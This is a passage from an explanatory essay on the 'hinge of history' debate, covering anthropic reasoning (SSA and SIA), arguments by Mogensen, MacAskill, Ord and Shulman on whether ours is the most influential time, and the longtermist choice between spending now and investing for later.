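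Adelstein denies that the Presumptuous Philosopher is an equally bad result for SIA. SIA can make you confident that some past event led to many people existing, but we often infer unlikely past events from what they would explain. SIA leaves the odds of future events unchanged, for the same reason that it cancels the Doomsday argument. SSA also has a presumptuous philosopher, who tells archaeologists to reject strong evidence of quadrillions of prehistoric humans because we would then have been born improbably late.

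Adelstein does not discuss importance, but a small change to the nuclear device example makes it a test of Mogensen's argument. Suppose that ten billion people are alive before the draw, and each has a tiny chance of disabling the device. Because humanity's whole future is at stake, they are the most important people who will ever live. By Mogensen's reasoning, their importance should make them about 95% sure that a fair generator will pick 47, even if they accept SIA. They can't avoid this conclusion by doubting their influence, as Mogensen is inclined to do, because they know they have it. But all of them exist whichever number comes up, so their importance is no evidence about the draw, and they should put the chance of 47 at one in 50.

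## The dispute over the hinge of history, and what longtermists should do

If a vast number of people will ever live, only a tiny fraction of them can be among the most influential, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if we were. Mogensen assumes that we are important and finds reason to doubt that the future will be vast, while MacAskill assumes a vast future and doubts that we are exceptionally influential. Both rely on SSA, which makes it improbable that both claims are true but doesn't determine which one we should reject.

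Whether we live at the hinge of history matters most to longtermists, who think the value of our actions depends mainly on their effects on the very long-run future. If we do, longtermists should probably spend their money and time now. If a more influential generation is coming, they could save their resources for it.

MacAskill defines influentialness with this choice in mind. The more expected good a unit of resources can do at a given time, if spent directly and not invested, the more influential that time is. Influentialness therefore depends on what people know as well as on what they have the opportunity to change. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one.

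MacAskill tests the hinge claim that we are "among the very most influential people ever", out of an astronomical number. Two views of history might support it. One is the time of perils, and the other is value lock-in, the idea that some technology will soon let the people or machines in control fix their values for the rest of history. His main example of lock-in is the view, associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that superintelligent AI will be that technology.

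### A prior of one in a million trillion

Suppose that a trillion trillion people are still to come, which would require settling only 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way. Under SSA, the prior probability that you are among the million most influential people is then one in a million trillion. MacAskill compares this to being dealt three royal flushes in a row. With a hundred trillion people, as in H2, the prior is one in a hundred million. Raising that prior to a credence of 10% would take evidence that is about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For a good randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05, that ratio is about three.

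Evidence can often overcome a low prior easily. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>, yet you should believe the cards are in that order when you see them. But if they come out in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when, as here, a reasonably plausible alternative would explain the evidence much better. For the hinge claim, the alternative is that we are reasoning badly.

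In a 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill estimated how much evidence could raise the odds that we live at the hinge of history. People at the real hinge would almost certainly have evidence of it, but so might people during the rise of Christianity, the Reformation or the world wars. If even 1% of other centuries offer such evidence, it multiplies the odds by at most 100, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

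In a footnote to the 2022 chapter, MacAskill accepts SIA and thinks it defeats the original Doomsday argument, but says that we must still ask whether we are among the most influential people, and refers readers to Mogensen's 2019 paper. He is right about his own prior, because SIA changes how confident we should be in a large population and the prior already assumes one.

However, MacAskill's prior has the same weakness as the importance argument, because it leaves out what we know about our place in history. If a trillion trillion people will live, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in ten trillion. Most of the prior's improbability comes from this factor, but we already know that we are roughly this early. Without it, the chance is one in 100,000 multiplied by the probability *q* that the most influential people live this early. If *q* is 0.1, the result is one in a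 million, a trillion times higher than MacAskill's prior.

One commenter on the 2019 post pointed out that our earliness needs explaining as much as our influence does, and offered three explanations: we are extremely lucky, we are not really early, or early people have no special influence. The second would be true if the future is short, as in Mogensen's argument, or if we live in a simulation.

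MacAskill accepts that our position in history should considerably raise our credence that ours is the most influential time. Humanity still lives on one planet, so a given sum of money is an unusually large share of its total resources, and anyone can communicate with almost anyone else. Economic growth is also abnormally fast. If the economy grew by just 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Based on these considerations, MacAskill put the probability of this being the most influential time at between 0.1% and 1% in 2019, though he called the range "very made-up". He remains doubtful because the considerations apply about as well to the next few thousand years as to the present.

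### Should the prior fall over time?

In reply to the post, Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written at length about existential risk, argued that MacAskill should not have spread the prior evenly over history, because extinction and lock-in can each happen only once. Even if the danger were the same in every century, the first such event would be more likely to come in an early century than in a late one.

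Ord illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession. The rule applies to an event that has the same unknown chance of happening in each period, with all values of that chance equally likely at the start. If the event has not happened in *n* periods, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(*n* + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a decisive event this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred to count lives instead of centuries, since many more people are alive now than in most earlier centuries. By his estimate, about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, which makes the chance about 1 in 20. He also preferred a different starting distribution, which halves both figures. Ordinary evidence could then easily raise the probability above 10%.

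MacAskill objected that these priors don't add up to one across people. Suppose you know that exactly three people will ever live. Under Laplace's rule, the first has a one in two chance of being the most influential. If it isn't the first, the second has a one in three chance, and if it's neither of them, the third has a one in four chance. The overall chance that one of the three is the most influential is then 3/4, but it should be 1, because one of them must be. By the same method, the first human should be 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even with billions still to come.

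Ord replied that he meant the rule for events that prevent later ones, and that he would not use it for superlatives like strength when the total population is known. The missing quarter is then the probability that no decisive event happens in any of the three lifetimes. So Ord's prior is about when history will be decided, while MacAskill's is about who can do the most good. The two can differ, because a decisive event that nobody can steer would make no one influential.

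Ord's rule also has a problem. If time is counted in centuries, the rule implies only a 1 in 2,001 chance that humanity would have got this far without a decisive event, which Ord conceded "reflects poorly on the prior". This doesn't undermine his more cautious claim that if you give any real weight to priors that favour early times, you can't dismiss the hinge claim as astronomically improbable before looking at the evidence.

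### Mogensen's reply: which average?

In his 2022 reply, Mogensen objects that MacAskill is discussing a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit called our time the hinge because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version implies that humanity will survive and spread through space, so if we knew it was true, we would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. Mogensen suggests requiring only that the *expected* future population be astronomical, and shows that the prior is then no longer tiny.

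Let *N* be the number of people still to come, in millions. If you knew *N*, your chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/*N*. Since you don't, under SSA you average 1/*N* over the possible futures, weighting each by its probability. The result, E(1/*N*), can be very different from 1/E(*N*), one divided by the average *N*.

Mogensen supposes a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, one person in 7,700 is among the million most influential. Multiplying by 10% gives a probability of at least one in 77,000, whatever happens in the other 90%. This is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

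Almost all of this probability comes from the future in which humanity dies out. If the other 90% goes to a future with a trillion trillion people, that future adds only about one in a million trillion. So if you learnt that you were among the million most influential people, and reasoned by SSA alone, you would become practically certain that yours was the last generation. Mogensen's 2022 defence of the hinge hypothesis therefore leads back to his 2019 argument, although he doesn't draw the connection in the reply.

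Neither Mogensen nor MacAskill discusses how SIA changes the calculation. SIA weights each future by its population, and the average of 1/*N* under those weights is exactly 1/E(*N*), the formula that Mogensen rejects. MacAskill, who accepts SIA, could therefore defend the formula as a prior for someone who doesn't yet know when they live. But once you learn that you belong to the present generation, the probabilities of the two futures return to 10% and 90%. Your chance of being among the million most influential people is then between one in 77,000 and one in 7,700, whatever the size of the long future, depending on how likely it is that the most influential people in that future are alive now.

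MacAskill also has an argument that doesn't depend on priors. An educated European in 1600 believed witches could summon storms, knew of almost no threat to humanity's survival and held moral views we now find appalling. We would want that person to pass their money on to us. Even in 1970, nobody had worked out the idea of nuclear winter, and population ethics was not yet a serious field. If knowledge keeps growing, later people should be able to do more good with the same resources than we can.

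Mogensen replies that MacAskill never clearly distinguishes direct spending from investment, since anything a longtermist does for the far future looks like an investment. And even if direct spending has become more effective over time, investing may have improved just as fast, in which case the trend gives us no reason to wait.

### Are we in a simulation?

We might also seem influential because we are in a simulation. In the 2019 post, MacAskill reasons that our descendants would especially want to study the most decisive period of history, just as historians today write more about the industrial revolution than about fourth-century Indonesia. If they ran detailed simulations of that period, most people who seemed to live at the hinge would be simulated. Preventing extinction in a simulation would probably achieve little, because the simulation might end soon anyway and its makers could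 start another. Like H3, the simulation hypothesis implies that many people seem important but are not. MacAskill is more inclined to suspect an ordinary mistake in our reasoning.

Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas MacAskill credits in the post, answered that simulations don't reduce the influence of the people who really live at the hinge. Suppose those people can affect 10<sup>60</sup> future lives, and that their descendants simulate each of them 10<sup>50</sup> times. If you seem to be one of them, you are almost certainly simulated. But the original person still affects ten billion times as many lives as there are simulated copies of that person, so nearly everything at stake in your choices depends on the unlikely case that you are real. Shulman allowed that this would change if simulations contained most of the value in history.

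This defends acting for the future, but simulations could still affect which era offers the best opportunities. In Shulman's example, people at the hinge affect 10<sup>60</sup> lives, while people at a less decisive time affect 10<sup>55</sup> and have 10<sup>42</sup> simulated copies. Someone who multiplies the lives at stake by their chance of being real gets 10<sup>10</sup> at the hinge and 10<sup>13</sup> at the other time, so the less decisive era looks a thousand times better. Someone who chooses a policy for everyone in their apparent situation, real or simulated, counts all 10<sup>60</sup> lives and prefers the hinge. The disagreement is more about decision theory than about how likely we are to be simulated.

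### Spend now or invest?

At a real return of 5% a year, money invested for 200 years grows about 17,000-fold. MacAskill takes this as a strong reason for longtermists to wait, unless the present offers unusually good opportunities. But much of that growth only keeps pace with the world economy. If returns exceed economic growth by one percentage point, the fund's share of the world economy grows about sevenfold. If influence depends on that share, spending now is better only if the same share does more than seven times as much good now as it would in 200 years.

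Waiting also works only if the fund survives and somebody is left to spend it. At Mogensen's figure of 15% per century for extinction risk, there is a 28% chance that nobody would be left after 200 years. One commenter on the 2019 post doubted that anyone knows how to pass resources reliably across centuries. The importance argument makes waiting look even worse, because a fund can't prevent an extinction that happens before anyone spends it. Mogensen's alternative, that we are nearly powerless, favours waiting only if later people will have more power than we do.

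If we can pass money on for at most a thousand years, then for this decision we need to compare ourselves only with people alive in that time, not with the trillions of trillions who might live later. MacAskill thinks this group may include up to hundreds of billions of people. If there are 100 billion, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100,000. MacAskill still finds it unlikely that people today are the most influential of the group.

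Shulman thought that influence per person probably declines over time, because populations grow and an earlier lock-in may leave later people nothing to decide. New fields also offer their best returns before they become crowded, so Shulman suggested that an extra altruist could have done more about long-run risks in 1960 than today, even though people knew less then. But this need not mean spending everything at once. If each doubling of spending in a period does the same amount of good, a period with ten times the influence should get ten times the money. Shulman added that the effective altruism movement had already invested most of its resources and was spending perhaps 1% or 2% a year. MacAskill agreed that longtermists should both spend and invest.

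MacAskill also did not think that longtermism depends on the hinge claim. He wrote in the post that, with so much at stake, even a 0.1% chance that we live at the most influential time might justify working on extinction risk.

A small chance of being among the most influential people is enough to justify acting only if it doesn't shrink as the future grows. A campaigner might have a one in 100 million chance of securing a trillion trillion lives, but only if they are among the million most influential people. On MacAskill's unadjusted prior, the campaign is worth a hundredth of a life in expectation. A larger future would not raise that value, because the prior would shrink in proportion, as with Hanson's leverage penalty. At a credence of 0.1% that the campaigner is among that million, the campaign is worth ten trillion lives. So the case for acting rests on the evidence that raises our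 credence above the prior, such as our early place in history, and not on the size of the future alone.

It also requires the danger to pass. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of extinction risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If the risk is the same in every century, removing all of this century's risk adds exactly one century to humanity's expected future, whether the risk is 15% or 1%. Each percentage point removed is therefore worth less when the risk is high.

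### MacAskill's change of view

By 2025 MacAskill had become much less sceptical about the importance of the present. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he contrasted two ways of forecasting. One assumes that broad historical trends will continue and that our time is probably ordinary. The other tries to understand the mechanisms behind a particular change. MacAskill had been informally comparing their records and thought the second had been consistently better at predicting the spread of COVID-19, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and progress in AI.

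MacAskill also thought the evidence about AI was far better than when he first wrote about the hinge. Models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research, which suggested that AI might soon automate its own development. Investment in AI was also rising from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. For this reason, he said "the next five or 10 years really are a special time". He acknowledged that superforecasters tended not to share his views.

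The forecasting record bears mainly on the charge of fishiness. If people who reason about mechanisms are often right, their belief that the present is special is less likely to be a mistake. But predicting a pandemic a few months ahead is much easier than comparing our influence with that of people thousands of years from now. The point about investment does more to answer MacAskill's earlier doubt, because it concerns this decade in particular, not just the next few millennia.

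In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published later by Forethought, the research organisation where he now works, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, or the uncertainty over how well it will go, to fall by about a third this century. At most two later centuries could then reduce it by as much, which would put ours among the three most decisive from now on. This falls short of the hinge claim as MacAskill defined it, because events could settle the future without anyone being able to steer them.

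*Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that people can shape the long-run future not only by preventing extinction but also by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill gave the example of the few people at AI companies who decide what character their systems will have, and who may influence how later, more powerful systems behave as a result.

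Lock-in would give Mogensen another reason to think that later people will matter less than we do, even if they never become safe from extinction. Lock-in would also make it less surprising that the most important people in a long history came early, since they would have left their successors little to decide.
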